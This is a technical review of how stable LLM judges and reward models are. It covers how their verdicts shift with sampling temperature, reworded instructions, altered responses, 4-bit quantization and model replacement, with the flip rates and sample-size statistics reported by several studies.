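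Randomness also affects averages and rankings less than individual verdicts. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It scored each response five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of a response's five scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. Yet the average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures, correlating at 0.88 with the intended ranking. The responses were fairly easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy.

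*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar result for two Qwen3 judges. Its measure of inconsistent verdicts on pairs of answers barely changed as the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.9, staying between 0.378 and 0.379 for the smaller judge on the harder test set. This is compatible with the flips that Yagubyan and Tamba found, because an overall rate can stay the same while individual verdicts change.

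### Rewording the instruction

Yagubyan also tried a second prompt on ten of the tasks, with 20 runs per prompt. The majority verdict changed in five of 20 cases (two judges on ten tasks each). Some of these changes may be due to chance, since two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt can produce different majorities on a close task. The second prompt also told the judge to work step by step, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

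JudgeSense, a benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, accounts for chance by subtracting each judge's agreement on identical prompts from its agreement across wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the main claim of an earlier version, which the current one replaces. The current version tests 25 judges from eight companies, none of them OpenAI, on 880 items. All the judges ran at temperature zero except Claude Opus 4.7, which had to run at its provider's default.

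Each of the four tasks has five instructions, which make ten possible pairs, and each item uses one pair. Two of the factuality instructions are "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Fact-check the statement below. Reply YES (correct) or NO (incorrect)." When the judge chooses between two texts, it receives them in both orders.

The table shows how much lower agreement was across wordings than between identical repeats, averaged over judges. The last column shows whether this average drop was reliably larger than 0.02, the smallest effect that Bellibatlu and colleagues consider practically meaningful.

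| Task | Items | What the judge decides | Mean loss of agreement | Reliably above 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | How coherent a text is, from 1 to 5 | 0.181 | yes |
| Factuality | 250 | Whether a statement is correct | 0.057 | yes |
| Preference | 130 | Which of two chatbot answers is better | 0.045 | no |
| Relevance | 250 | Which of two passages better fits a medical query | 0.034 | no |

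A loss of 0.181 means that about 18 more verdicts per 100 items changed after a rewording than after an identical repeat. The averages exclude judges that gave the same verdict on fewer than 90% of identical repeats for that task. Including them lowers the coherence loss to 0.158 and changes the other three by 0.005 or less.

The last column depends on how the analysis treats related judges. Seven of the 25 come from one company, and models from the same company share training data and methods, so they may react to a rewording in the same way. If the analysis counts every judge as independent, all four tasks pass the 0.02 test. If it groups judges by company, the uncertainty grows by about half, and preference narrowly fails while relevance clearly fails. The results also depend on the threshold, since only coherence would pass at 0.05, even with every judge counted as independent.

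Wording may still affect preference or relevance despite the failed test. For 13 of the 24 judges included for relevance and 13 of the 20 included for preference, there were too few items to detect an effect as small as the one observed.

The coherence result is the clearest in the study, but the five-point scale explains much of it, because a judge with five possible scores has more ways to change its verdict than a judge with two. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped scores of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the average loss of agreement on coherence fell from 0.181 to 0.074. This reduced the loss from about three times that of factuality to about 1.3 times, though a different cutoff would give a different figure.

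Most changes in coherence scores were also only one point. A one-point change is still a problem for an evaluator who cares whether a text scored 3 or 4, but it matters less for comparing averages. Reducing the scale to two categories hides shifts in the judge's ratings that stay within one category, but it doesn't make the judge any steadier.

The scores were not very accurate either. The best judge matched the human coherence rating on 45% of texts, while always answering "4" would have matched on 35%. The human rating was a rounded average of three people's scores, so an exact match may be a demanding standard.

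A judge that scores consistently on identical prompts may still change its scores when the prompt is reworded. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same coherence score every time it received an identical prompt, but its score changed on a third of the texts after a rewording. Gemini 3.7 Flash's agreement was 90% on identical prompts and 84% after a rewording. An evaluator who tested only identical prompts would have chosen Llama, the less stable judge for a pipeline whose instructions might change.

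Noise can also hide a judge's sensitivity to wording. DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only 0.054 on coherence, but its verdicts changed on a third of prompts when they were repeated verbatim, even at temperature zero, so the small loss is not evidence of stability. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran one judge through an agent harness, its repeat agreement fell, which made it look less sensitive to wording.

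The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of task. Among judges with high enough repeat agreement, the loss on coherence ranged from 0.062 to 0.332. The earlier version of the study had concluded that the task matters more than the judge, but it had tested only three judges, all from Anthropic, which happened to behave alike. Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters did not improve consistently with size.

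All these results assume that the paired instructions mean the same thing, and nobody has independently checked this. Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded an automated check that had approved every pair, because the checking models had been exposed to the test of equivalence they were supposed to verify. The paired instructions also differ in ways other than wording. Some put the text to be judged earlier in the prompt, and reading difficulty within a pair can differ by almost four US school grades.

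This worry is smaller for coherence than for the other tasks, because all five published instructions ask for a coherence score from 1 to 5 and describe the ends of the scale in the same words, "incoherent" and "very coherent". A careful reader is unlikely to think they ask for different scores. But the study used only five instructions per task, all in English, so the size of the loss may be different for other rewordings. The study also can't show which instruction is best, because it paired different instructions with different items.

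### Changing the response instead of the instruction

A judge may also react to superficial features of the response it is judging. Dev and colleagues built the Judge Reliability Harness at RAND to test this. The software takes responses with known labels, uses a language model to alter them, and checks whether the judge gives each altered response the correct label. Dev and colleagues call a test a consistency test if the label should stay the same and a discriminative test if it should change.

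The consistency tests change one feature at a time. Three alter only the layout, by adding or removing blank lines, inserting extra spaces or indenting lines. Others paraphrase, lengthen or shorten the response. Another sends the unchanged response again. The main discriminative test, the label flip, rewrites a response so that it deserves the opposite verdict while keeping its topic and structure.

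Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. Three of their four benchmarks used single responses: PERSUADE, a set of school essays graded from 1 to 6; HarmBench, which covers harmful content; and FORTRESS, which covers threats to national security and public safety. GPT-4o-mini altered the responses, and Gemini 3 Pro checked that the changes had worked. Each test used about ten items. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the expected label, averaged over the four judges.

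| Change to the response | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical repeats) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout (range over three tests) | 35–52.5% | 50–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65% |
| Shorter | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Label flip | – | 63.3% | 50% |

These scores compare the judge's verdict with the expected label, not with the verdict the judge gave before the change, so they don't measure stability. A judge that gave an essay a 3 every time would be stable, but it would score zero on that essay if the expected grade was 4.

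The first row is therefore the baseline. On PERSUADE, judges matched the expected grade on only 37.5% of unchanged essays, and they matched it more often in two of the three layout tests. Low match rates on altered essays are thus weak evidence of how layout affects judges, and may mostly reflect the difficulty of matching an exact grade on a six-point scale.

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes reduce reliability more than wording changes do. The HarmBench results partly support this, since the layout scores are below both the baseline and the paraphrase score. On FORTRESS, however, layout changes left scores close to the baseline, while paraphrasing lowered them by 26 percentage points. The best judge on paraphrased responses (70%) scored lower than the worst judge on unchanged ones (75%). Paraphrasing may have lowered scores because GPT-4o-mini softened dangerous details,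 in which case the judges may have been right to change their verdicts. Human reviewers saw no need to edit the altered responses, but small omissions can be hard to spot in security topics.

In the label-flip test on FORTRESS, the judges gave the expected verdict on only half of the responses rewritten to deserve the opposite label. If the rewrites worked as intended, the judges often failed to detect the change. Most consistency scores on this benchmark were higher, so a test with only changes that should not affect the verdict would not have revealed this weakness.

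The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, contains records of AI agents carrying out harmful multi-step tasks. The harness edited 16 records to break the grading rules and 16 to meet them. People had to correct 14 of the 16 rule-breaking records, partly because the editing model's safety training interfered. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama each gave the expected verdict on 14 of the rule-breaking records, and Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet for this benchmark, did so on 11. On the records that met the rules, Gemini gave 12 correct verdicts and the other three models gave 15 each.

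With so few items, differences like these may be due to chance. Even if the gap between 14 and 11 came from Opus missing three records that another judge caught and catching none that the other missed, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.25. With ten items, a judge that gets five right has a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of about 24% to 76%, and a judge that gets eight right has one of about 49% to 94%. These intervals overlap too much to rank the two judges. Averaging over four judges helps less than it seems to, because they all judged the same items and one badly altered response could mislead them all.

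Small samples can still reveal large failures. A judge that is normally right 90% of the time would get four or fewer of ten items right only about once in 7,000 trials. A score of 40% is therefore strong evidence that something is wrong with the judge, the altered responses or the expected labels. A perfect score is less informative, because a judge that fails on a quarter of all items would still get ten in a row right about 6% of the time. The harness is therefore better for finding problems with a particular judge than for showing that it has none. Dev and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

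### The argument that prompt sensitivity is a scoring artifact

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to wording comes from how evaluators score their answers. Many benchmarks use rigid rules to find a model's answer. If a reworded prompt leads the model to write "fifty years" where the answer key has "50 years", a rule that compares words will mark the answer down even though it is correct. On this view, language-model judges reduce the problem of prompt sensitivity because they can recognise that the two answers mean the same thing.

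To test this, they gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 different prompts for each benchmark. They scored the replies with conventional rules, where these existed, and with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

The largest contrast came from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under the conventional method, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to the options, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the judge scored the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation was about half a percentage point. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent, with the average correlation between rankings under different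 prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

The problem here was rigid scoring, which could also be fixed without a judge. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, the conventional scorer used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions. Its rankings were as steady as the judge's, with correlations of 0.96 for both.

Hua and colleagues also asked three students to mark a sample of replies. The judge agreed closely with the students' majority verdict overall (kappa 0.92), but less so on questions about stories (0.67). The overall agreement supports the claim that the judge was recognising correct answers rather than passing everything.

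The students' marks also show that some sensitivity to wording was real. On 27% of the sampled questions, the tested model was right under some of the 12 prompts and wrong under others. The figure was 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Average accuracy hardly changed because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

This argument is difficult to apply to judges, mainly because Hua and colleagues reworded the prompts of the models being tested and kept the judge's own instruction the same for each benchmark. JudgeSense rewords the judge's instruction and describes this as one of the new parts of its work. The two studies can therefore both be right, because a judge can give steady scores to differently worded answers and still change its verdict when its own instruction changes.

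The tasks were also very different. Hua and colleagues' judge was given the correct answer and only had to check for a match, whereas the judges in JudgeSense had no reference answer, and coherence may have no single correct score. A result from the first kind of task gives little reason to expect stability on the second.

A scoring artifact could still affect JudgeSense, because its parser counts any reply it can't read as a disagreement. This can't explain the coherence result, since at most 0.8% of any judge's coherence replies were unreadable. It may explain part of the smaller loss on relevance, where 5% or more of some judges' replies were unreadable. Two of the five relevance instructions ask for A or B without ruling out other text, so changing the instruction could change how often the parser fails.

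## Experiments that run the same judge at lower numerical precision

Experiments on precision keep the prompt the same and quantize the judge's weights, which means storing the billions of numbers the model learned in training with fewer bits each. A judge with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight and a little over 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

### How 4-bit quantization works

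Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software has to move every weight to one of 16 levels. It first divides the weights into small groups and gives each group its own scale, s. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues use this rule for each weight w:

s = max|w| / 7.5

stored integer = round(w/s), limited to the range −8 to 7

When the model runs, it multiplies each stored integer by s to get an approximate weight. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.75, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04, and its scale s is 0.1. The stored integers are 7, −3, 1 and 0, which stand for 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. If the inputs to these weights are 1, 2, 1 and 3, the weighted sum falls from 0.34 to 0.20. A model makes a very large number of these small errors. Many cancel out, and the rest shift its scores or logits.

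One large weight makes the levels coarser for its whole group. If the group also contained a weight of 3, the scale would rise to 0.4, and both 0.11 and 0.04 would become 0. Using small groups limits the number of weights that lose precision this way.

*The Vulnerability Window* compares four ways of choosing the levels. Round-to-nearest uses equally spaced levels, as in the example, with 128 weights to a group. NF4 puts its levels closer together near zero, where most weights lie, so it would turn 0.04 into about 0.06 instead of 0. FP4 stores each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number, with wider gaps between larger values. NF4 and FP4 both use groups of 64. The bitsandbytes library uses FP4 by default for 4-bit models, while NF4 needs an extra setting.

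GPTQ, the fourth method, runs sample text called calibration data through the model and adjusts the rounding to keep each layer's outputs close to the originals. In the example, storing 0.11 as 0.2 instead of 0.1 makes that weight less accurate but brings the sum to 0.30, much closer to 0.34. GPTQ looks for such trade-offs across many inputs.

### Flip rates of quantized reward models

*The Vulnerability Window* appears to be the only published study that measures how quantization changes a judge's verdicts. It compares eight reward models with their 4-bit copies. Six are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and have 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the other two are from GRM, a separately developed series. Every version scored 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark that labels one answer in each pair as better. Reward models don't sample text, so temperature doesn't affect their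 scores.

The table gives the flip rate for each Skywork model, with the change in accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

| Base model | Accuracy at 16 bits | NF4 | FP4 | Round-to-nearest | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 87.5% | 6.8% (−2.1) | 12.3% (−5.5) | 12.3% (−5.0) | 7.7% (−2.8) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 88.4% | 4.0% (−0.03) | 7.0% (−2.1) | 7.0% (−1.5) | 9.2% (−4.2) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 92.1% | 3.6% (−1.0) | 5.4% (−2.6) | 6.2% (−3.3) | 4.5% (−1.5) |
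| Llama 3.2 3B | 93.2% | 2.4% (−0.9) | 3.6% (−1.5) | 3.0% (−0.3) | 2.8% (−1.3) |
| Qwen3 4B | 94.9% | 1.2% (−0.4) | 1.9% (−0.6) | 2.3% (−0.6) | 1.8% (−0.6) |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.1% | 1.2% (−0.2) | 1.4% (−0.1) | 1.6% (−0.7) | 1.1% (−0.1) |

Llama 3.2 1B under NF4 is the clearest case of verdicts changing while accuracy stays almost the same. The model chose the better answer in 88.41% of pairs at 16 bits and 88.38% at 4 bits. Yet 119 of its 2,985 verdicts changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. The net loss was one pair (McNemar's test, p = 1). The 95% interval for the change in accuracy is about −0.7 to +0.7 percentage points, which rules out a large change.

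Gains and losses rarely cancelled out so completely. All 24 accuracy changes in the table are losses, and 15 remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Under FP4, the smallest model lost 265 correct verdicts and gained 101. An evaluator who checked only accuracy would have noticed that drop, but would have had little reason to suspect that Llama 3.2 1B had changed 4% of its verdicts under NF4.

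Flip rates fell steeply as models grew. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, the flip rate fell by a factor of five to nine, depending on the quantization method. Within any one model, the worst method caused at most 2.3 times as many flips as the best. The paper's figures therefore suggest that the choice of model matters more than the choice of quantization method, although the paper says the opposite.

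NF4 flipped fewer verdicts than round-to-nearest on all six models. GPTQ was less predictable. In the layers the researchers checked, it kept outputs three to five times closer to the originals than round-to-nearest did, yet it flipped more verdicts on Llama 3.2 1B. GPTQ is designed to preserve each layer's outputs, but a small error in those outputs can still reverse a close verdict.

Flip rates also varied with the type of question, reaching 12–13% on RewardBench's adversarial instruction-following questions but only the low single digits on easy chat questions. A flip rate measured on one mixture of questions may therefore not apply to another. The two GRM models had flip rates between 2.7% and 5.0%.

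### How well margins predict the flips

Quantization flips fewer verdicts in larger reward models because fewer of their comparisons have margins that are small relative to the disturbance it adds. In the Qwen3 models under NF4, the typical disturbance, σ, fell from 34% of the spread in margins at 0.6 billion parameters to 10% at 8 billion. The paper calls margins smaller than 2σ the "vulnerability window", and the share of comparisons inside it fell from 24.9% to 7.0%. Across 30 combinations of model and method, between 89% and 100% of flips occurred inside the window.

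The margin model, Φ(−|m|/σ), was less accurate about how many verdicts would flip, predicting too many in all 30 combinations. For Llama 3.2 1B under NF4, it predicted that 7.3% would flip, and 3.8% did. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 2.1% and 1.2%. Most of the excess was in right-to-wrong flips, and the researchers could not explain it.

Evaluators can get a better estimate by counting flips directly, which needs no human labels. On RewardBench, the flip rate in a sample of 200 pairs predicted the rate in the remaining pairs with an average error of 1.0 percentage point, compared with 2.4 for the margin model. But a measured rate is less accurate on different data. When RewardBench flip rates were used to predict the rates on a set of mathematics problems, the average error was 3.4 points. The margin model's error was 0.6 points, because it adjusted for the different margins on the new problems.

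Margins are most useful for finding the verdicts at risk of flipping. If an evaluator picks one flipped and one unflipped pair from RewardBench at random, the flipped pair has the smaller margin about 93% of the time. The normal curve doesn't improve this result, which depends only on the margins.

The researchers then tested three chat models as pairwise judges that answer "A" or "B".

| Judge | Accuracy at 16 bits | Method | Predicted flip rate | Actual flip rate |
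|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0% | NF4 | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.0% | Round-to-nearest | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.6% | NF4 | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.6% | Round-to-nearest | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.4% | NF4 | 20.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.4% | Round-to-nearest | 23.6% | 37.6% |

The formula is not a reliable upper limit for these judges because it can underestimate how many verdicts change. The largest underestimate was for Qwen2.5 3B under round-to-nearest, which changed 37.6% of its verdicts, compared with a predicted 23.6%. Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50% of pairs, so the 4-bit copy had lost much of the original's pattern of preferences. The formula gives a flip probability of about 0.1% at a margin of 3σ, but judges also flipped at margins between 3σ and 5σ. Large disturbances were evidently more common than a normal distribution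 predicts.

Qwen2.5 7B, the most accurate of the three, changed 190 verdicts under round-to-nearest, 94 from right to wrong and 96 from wrong to right. Its number of correct verdicts rose by only two, so accuracy is again a poor measure of how many verdicts changed.

None of these judges wrote out its reasoning before the verdict, though many judges do in practice. Results for other tasks suggest that reasoning could make flips more common. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, models that solved school mathematics problems in several written steps had flip rates of 12–30% after 8-bit or 4-bit quantization with bitsandbytes, compared with 2–4% on trivia questions with short answers. But the trivia questions were also easier, so the written steps may not explain the whole difference.

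### When a flip does harm

To test whether flips led to worse choices, the researchers had reward models pick the best of 16 solutions to each of 2,319 mathematics problems. Under NF4, the choices of four models with up to 3 billion parameters changed for the worse 104 times and for the better 80 times, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

The effect was clearer when the wrong solutions were persuasive. For each of 1,260 mathematics problems, the researchers combined one correct solution with three wrong ones that another language model had written to look convincing. Some of the wrong solutions fooled the judges even at full precision. The table shows how quantization changed the results. For reward models, the figures are numbers of problems on which the top-ranked solution switched from correct to wrong or from wrong to correct. For the two chat models, they are numbers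 of comparisons between the correct solution and one wrong solution.

| Judge | Method | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Skywork models below 8B | Round-to-nearest | 146 | 54 |
| Four Skywork models below 8B | NF4 | 73 | 35 |
| Two GRM models | Round-to-nearest | 51 | 31 |
| Two GRM models | NF4 | 13 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Round-to-nearest | 64 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | NF4 | 73 | 35 |
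| Mistral 7B | Round-to-nearest | 66 | 140 |
| Mistral 7B | NF4 | 61 | 125 |

Quantization to 4-bit NF4 had opposite effects on Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. The share of comparisons in which Qwen preferred the wrong solution rose from 4.9% to 5.9%, while Mistral's fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Chance would not easily explain either change. The Skywork and GRM reward models also moved in opposite directions under NF4. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a 4-bit judge is easier to mislead, and results from one model family may not apply to another.

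The smallest Skywork model changed the most. It ranked a wrong solution first on 5.9% of problems before quantization, 10.5% after round-to-nearest quantization and 7.0% after GPTQ. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model barely changed under any method.

Quantization can cause more harmful flips (right to wrong) than helpful ones (wrong to right) even when wrong verdicts are less stable, because the judge starts with more right verdicts. Across RewardBench and the persuasive solutions, the smallest Skywork model under round-to-nearest quantization had 2,511 comparisons inside the vulnerability window. It had originally judged about 2,064 of them correctly and 447 incorrectly. Quantization changed 16.1% of the correct verdicts and 30.7% of the incorrect ones, producing 332 harmful flips and 137 helpful ones.

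Making the wrong solutions more persuasive did not make quantization more harmful. When the researchers used a stronger model to write the wrong solutions and kept only the most attractive ones, quantization had no clear effect on any reward model. Many of these solutions already scored higher than the correct one at 16 bits, which left fewer correct verdicts for quantization to reverse.

### When the judge picks one of 64 answers

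Quantization had a much larger effect on which candidate a reward model selected from a long list. The researchers gave the 16-bit and NF4 versions of the Llama 3.2 1B reward model the same 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. The two versions' accuracy on RewardBench differed by only 0.03 points, but they selected different solutions on 50.3% of the problems. In nearly a third of these cases, at least one version had given several solutions the same top score, and a fixed rule broke the tie. Excluding these cases, the selections differed on 34.5% of the problems.

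The selected solutions gave different final answers on only 4.5% of problems, because many solutions reached the same answer in different ways. The 16-bit version's selections were correct 0.8 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval of −0.1 to 1.7, so the test doesn't establish which version chooses better.

Five other combinations of reward model and method gave similar results. Across all six, selections without ties differed on 14.6–65.7% of problems, and final answers differed on 2.6–9.6%. The best of 64 solutions often scores only slightly higher than others, so a small change in scores can change which ranks first.

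How often a different selection means a different answer depends on the task. In mathematics, two solutions with the same answer may be equally useful. If the candidates were essays or medical explanations, there might be no simple way to tell whether a different selection was better.

With 32 candidates per problem, round-to-nearest quantization lowered the smallest Skywork model's accuracy by about 1 percentage point. Using 16 bits to rescore the quarter of candidates with scores closest to the top score recovered about 80% of this loss. In a similar test that used the 8-billion-parameter model for rescoring, selecting the same number of top candidates worked at least as well as using a cutoff based on σ.

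### Flip rates at 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits

Studies of ordinary question answering cover more levels of precision. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced flips as a measure of the effects of compression and found flip rates of up to 13.6% in 8-bit and 4-bit models whose accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original model's. Larger models usually flipped less, but Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters still had flip rates of 3–8% at 4 bits.

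Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compressed five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in *Accuracy is Not Enough*. The table gives the range of flip rates on MMLU, which tests academic knowledge with four options per question, and PIQA, which tests practical common sense with two options.

| Format | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.3–1.1% | 1.1–2.0% |
| 6-bit | 0.8–2.2% | 1.6–3.5% |
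| 4-bit, mixed precision | 2.5–3.9% | 2.7–5.4% |
| 4-bit, uniform | 2.9–6.1% | 4.1–6.3% |
| 2-bit | 7.6–13.1% | 6.9–17.0% |

The mixed 4-bit format keeps sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. It caused fewer flips than the uniform format for every model on both tests and used only slightly more memory.

PIQA is closer to pairwise judging than MMLU is, because it has two options, so every changed answer moves from right to wrong or back and counts as a flip. On MMLU, a change from one wrong option to another doesn't count. The models also scored only 29–34% on MMLU, where guessing would score 25%. The table is therefore good evidence that flips increase as precision falls, but it can't give the flip rate for a particular judge.

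Format names can be misleading about precision. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, measured model files and found that two "3-bit" versions used 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight. Ferrara tested models with 27 and 31 billion parameters on prompts that contained stereotypes. The share of answers that challenged or declined the stereotype stayed within 5 percentage points of its 16-bit level down to 4.0 measured bits, but fell by 25 to 54 points at 2.8 bits and below. Two of the most compressed versions often just repeated the prompt. The models were not acting as judges, but a judge that just repeated its prompt would return no readable verdict.

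Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, report much larger changes, but they measure the share of questions that both versions answer correctly rather than the flip rate. For Mistral 7B at 6 bits, this share was 68.2% on a set of science questions. They describe the remaining 31.8% as flips, although it includes questions that both versions got wrong. The two versions were 80.8% and 71.0% accurate, so only one of them was right on (80.8 − 68.2) + (71.0 − 68.2), or 15.4%, of the questions.

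Even 15.4% may overstate the effect of precision. Mistral's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.54 at 16 bits to 6.98 at 8 bits, but was only slightly higher, at 7.06, in a 4-bit format. Such a large increase at the mildest compression suggests that Rababah and colleagues scored the 16-bit model under different conditions from the compressed ones. Qamar and colleagues used the same compression software on the same Mistral model and found 8-bit flip rates of about 1% or less on both tests in the table.

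### The effect of the calibration sample

The results of methods such as GPTQ also depend on which sample texts are used for calibration. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compared GPTQ with AWQ, another 4-bit method that uses calibration data. Singh drew five random samples of 128 texts each from the same collection and ran both methods on each sample. Singh tested four models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

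In five of the eight combinations of model and test, whether GPTQ or AWQ was more accurate depended on the sample. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, GPTQ's accuracy varied by 4.8 percentage points across the five samples and AWQ's by 3.5. Their average accuracies differed by 0.58 points, but on 17.7% of questions one method was right and the other wrong.

Three of the five reversals came from GSM8K, where Singh used only 1,000 questions and the differences between methods were mostly too small to measure reliably. The evidence from MMLU is stronger. Changing the calibration sample there moved accuracy more than would be expected from the choice of questions, and the ranking reversed for two of the four models. Averaging over five calibration samples made the ranking more stable in most cases.

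Singh did not test judges, but the result is relevant to *The Vulnerability Window*, which compared methods using one set of calibration data. GPTQ might not perform as poorly on Llama 3.2 1B with a different set.

Singh also gives a formula for how many questions an evaluator needs to show that two versions are equally accurate within a chosen tolerance:

n = 6.18 × flip rate / tolerance²

If the true difference is zero and the tolerance is 2 percentage points, the test needs about 620 questions to have an 80% chance of success at a flip rate of 4%, and about 1,850 at a flip rate of 12%. Judges that flip more often need more questions because flips make the net change in accuracy less certain.

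### Larger judges, 8-bit formats and safety classifiers

No flip rates appear to have been published for quantized judges with more than 8 billion parameters, or for judges in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. *The Vulnerability Window* covers only 4-bit weights, and its tests of harm and selection use only mathematics. Its results by model size suggest that larger judges would flip less often, but nobody seems to have checked this for the much larger models that evaluators often use.

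General tests give some reason to expect smaller effects at 8 bits. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) found that 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 models, the largest with 405 billion parameters, kept more than 99% of the originals' average accuracy. In *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025), simple rounding to FP8 kept 99.6%, while rounding to two newer 4-bit formats kept 88% and 95%. But individual answers can change even when average accuracy barely does. Singh examined 309 published comparisons that included FP8, 8-bit integer and 4-bit versions of Llama 3.1 models. In the median comparison, accuracy moved by 0.9 percentage points, while 4.8% of answers changed between right and wrong.

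Evidence on safety classifiers is also limited. Fedorov and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3-1B, a model that labels prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, with a 4-bit version small enough to run on a phone. In English, the false-positive rate (the share of safe text labeled unsafe) was slightly lower for the 4-bit version, at 8.4% compared with 9.0%. The rate rose in six of the eight other languages, and in German it more than doubled, from 6.0% to 13.5%.

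This comparison can't isolate the effect of precision, because Fedorov and colleagues also removed parts of the model and trained it to imitate a larger classifier. They report error rates for each version, but not how many individual labels changed.

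## Comparisons across judge models, software harnesses and parsers

Evaluators often replace a judge when a provider releases a new version, and sometimes change the surrounding software too. If a benchmark score then changes, the cause could be the new model, the harness that calls it or the parser that reads its replies.

### Replacing the judge

Yang and colleagues compared the effect of moving to a larger model with that of moving to a newer release. They tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters, four successive versions of MiniMax from M2 to M2.7, and two models from other companies, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro. All the judges ran at a temperature of 0.1 on four datasets: LLMBar, whose 419 pairs of answers are designed to mislead judges; 894 general pairs from PandaLM; 1,997 pairs from Chatbot Arena; and Judge's Verdict, which has 200 answers to technical questions,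 each with one of three grades.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B accuracy | Qwen3 32B accuracy | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Of the upgrades in the two model families, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters made a difference that remained significant after Yang and colleagues corrected for 18 McNemar tests. It raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also helped on Chatbot Arena. The smallest judge did no better than guessing on LLMBar, so it had a lot of room to improve.

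Successive MiniMax releases differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points. Many individual verdicts may still have changed, since accuracy can stay stable even when many verdicts flip. Yang and colleagues don't report flip rates between releases.

The choice of test items also matters at this scale. Drawing a different sample from Chatbot Arena changed a judge's accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. A team that tested two releases on different samples could mistake that variation for an improvement.

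Larger and newer judges were less sensitive to the order of the answers, but all of them still changed some choices. When Yang and colleagues swapped the answers in LLMBar, Qwen3 1.7B changed its choice on 32.0% of pairs and the MiniMax judges on 11.7% to 14.7%, with the newest release, M2.7, at the top of that range. Across the eight Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, more accurate judges flipped less often (a correlation of −0.96). Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a judge that flips on a pair is right in one order and wrong in the other. A judge that flips on 32% of pairs therefore can't average more than 84% accuracy over both orders.

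Adding votes did little to make up for a weak judge. Yang and colleagues sampled each judge repeatedly at temperature 0.7 and found that its errors on LLMBar were correlated across samples, at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax. Taking five votes from Qwen3 1.7B instead of one raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%, or about eight more correct pairs. Predictions of panel accuracy on LLMBar had a median error of 7.8 points when they assumed independent votes, compared with 0.8 when they used the formula for correlated votes.

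Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors were independent. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine leading judges from seven model families together provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

### Repeatable judges that depend on answer order

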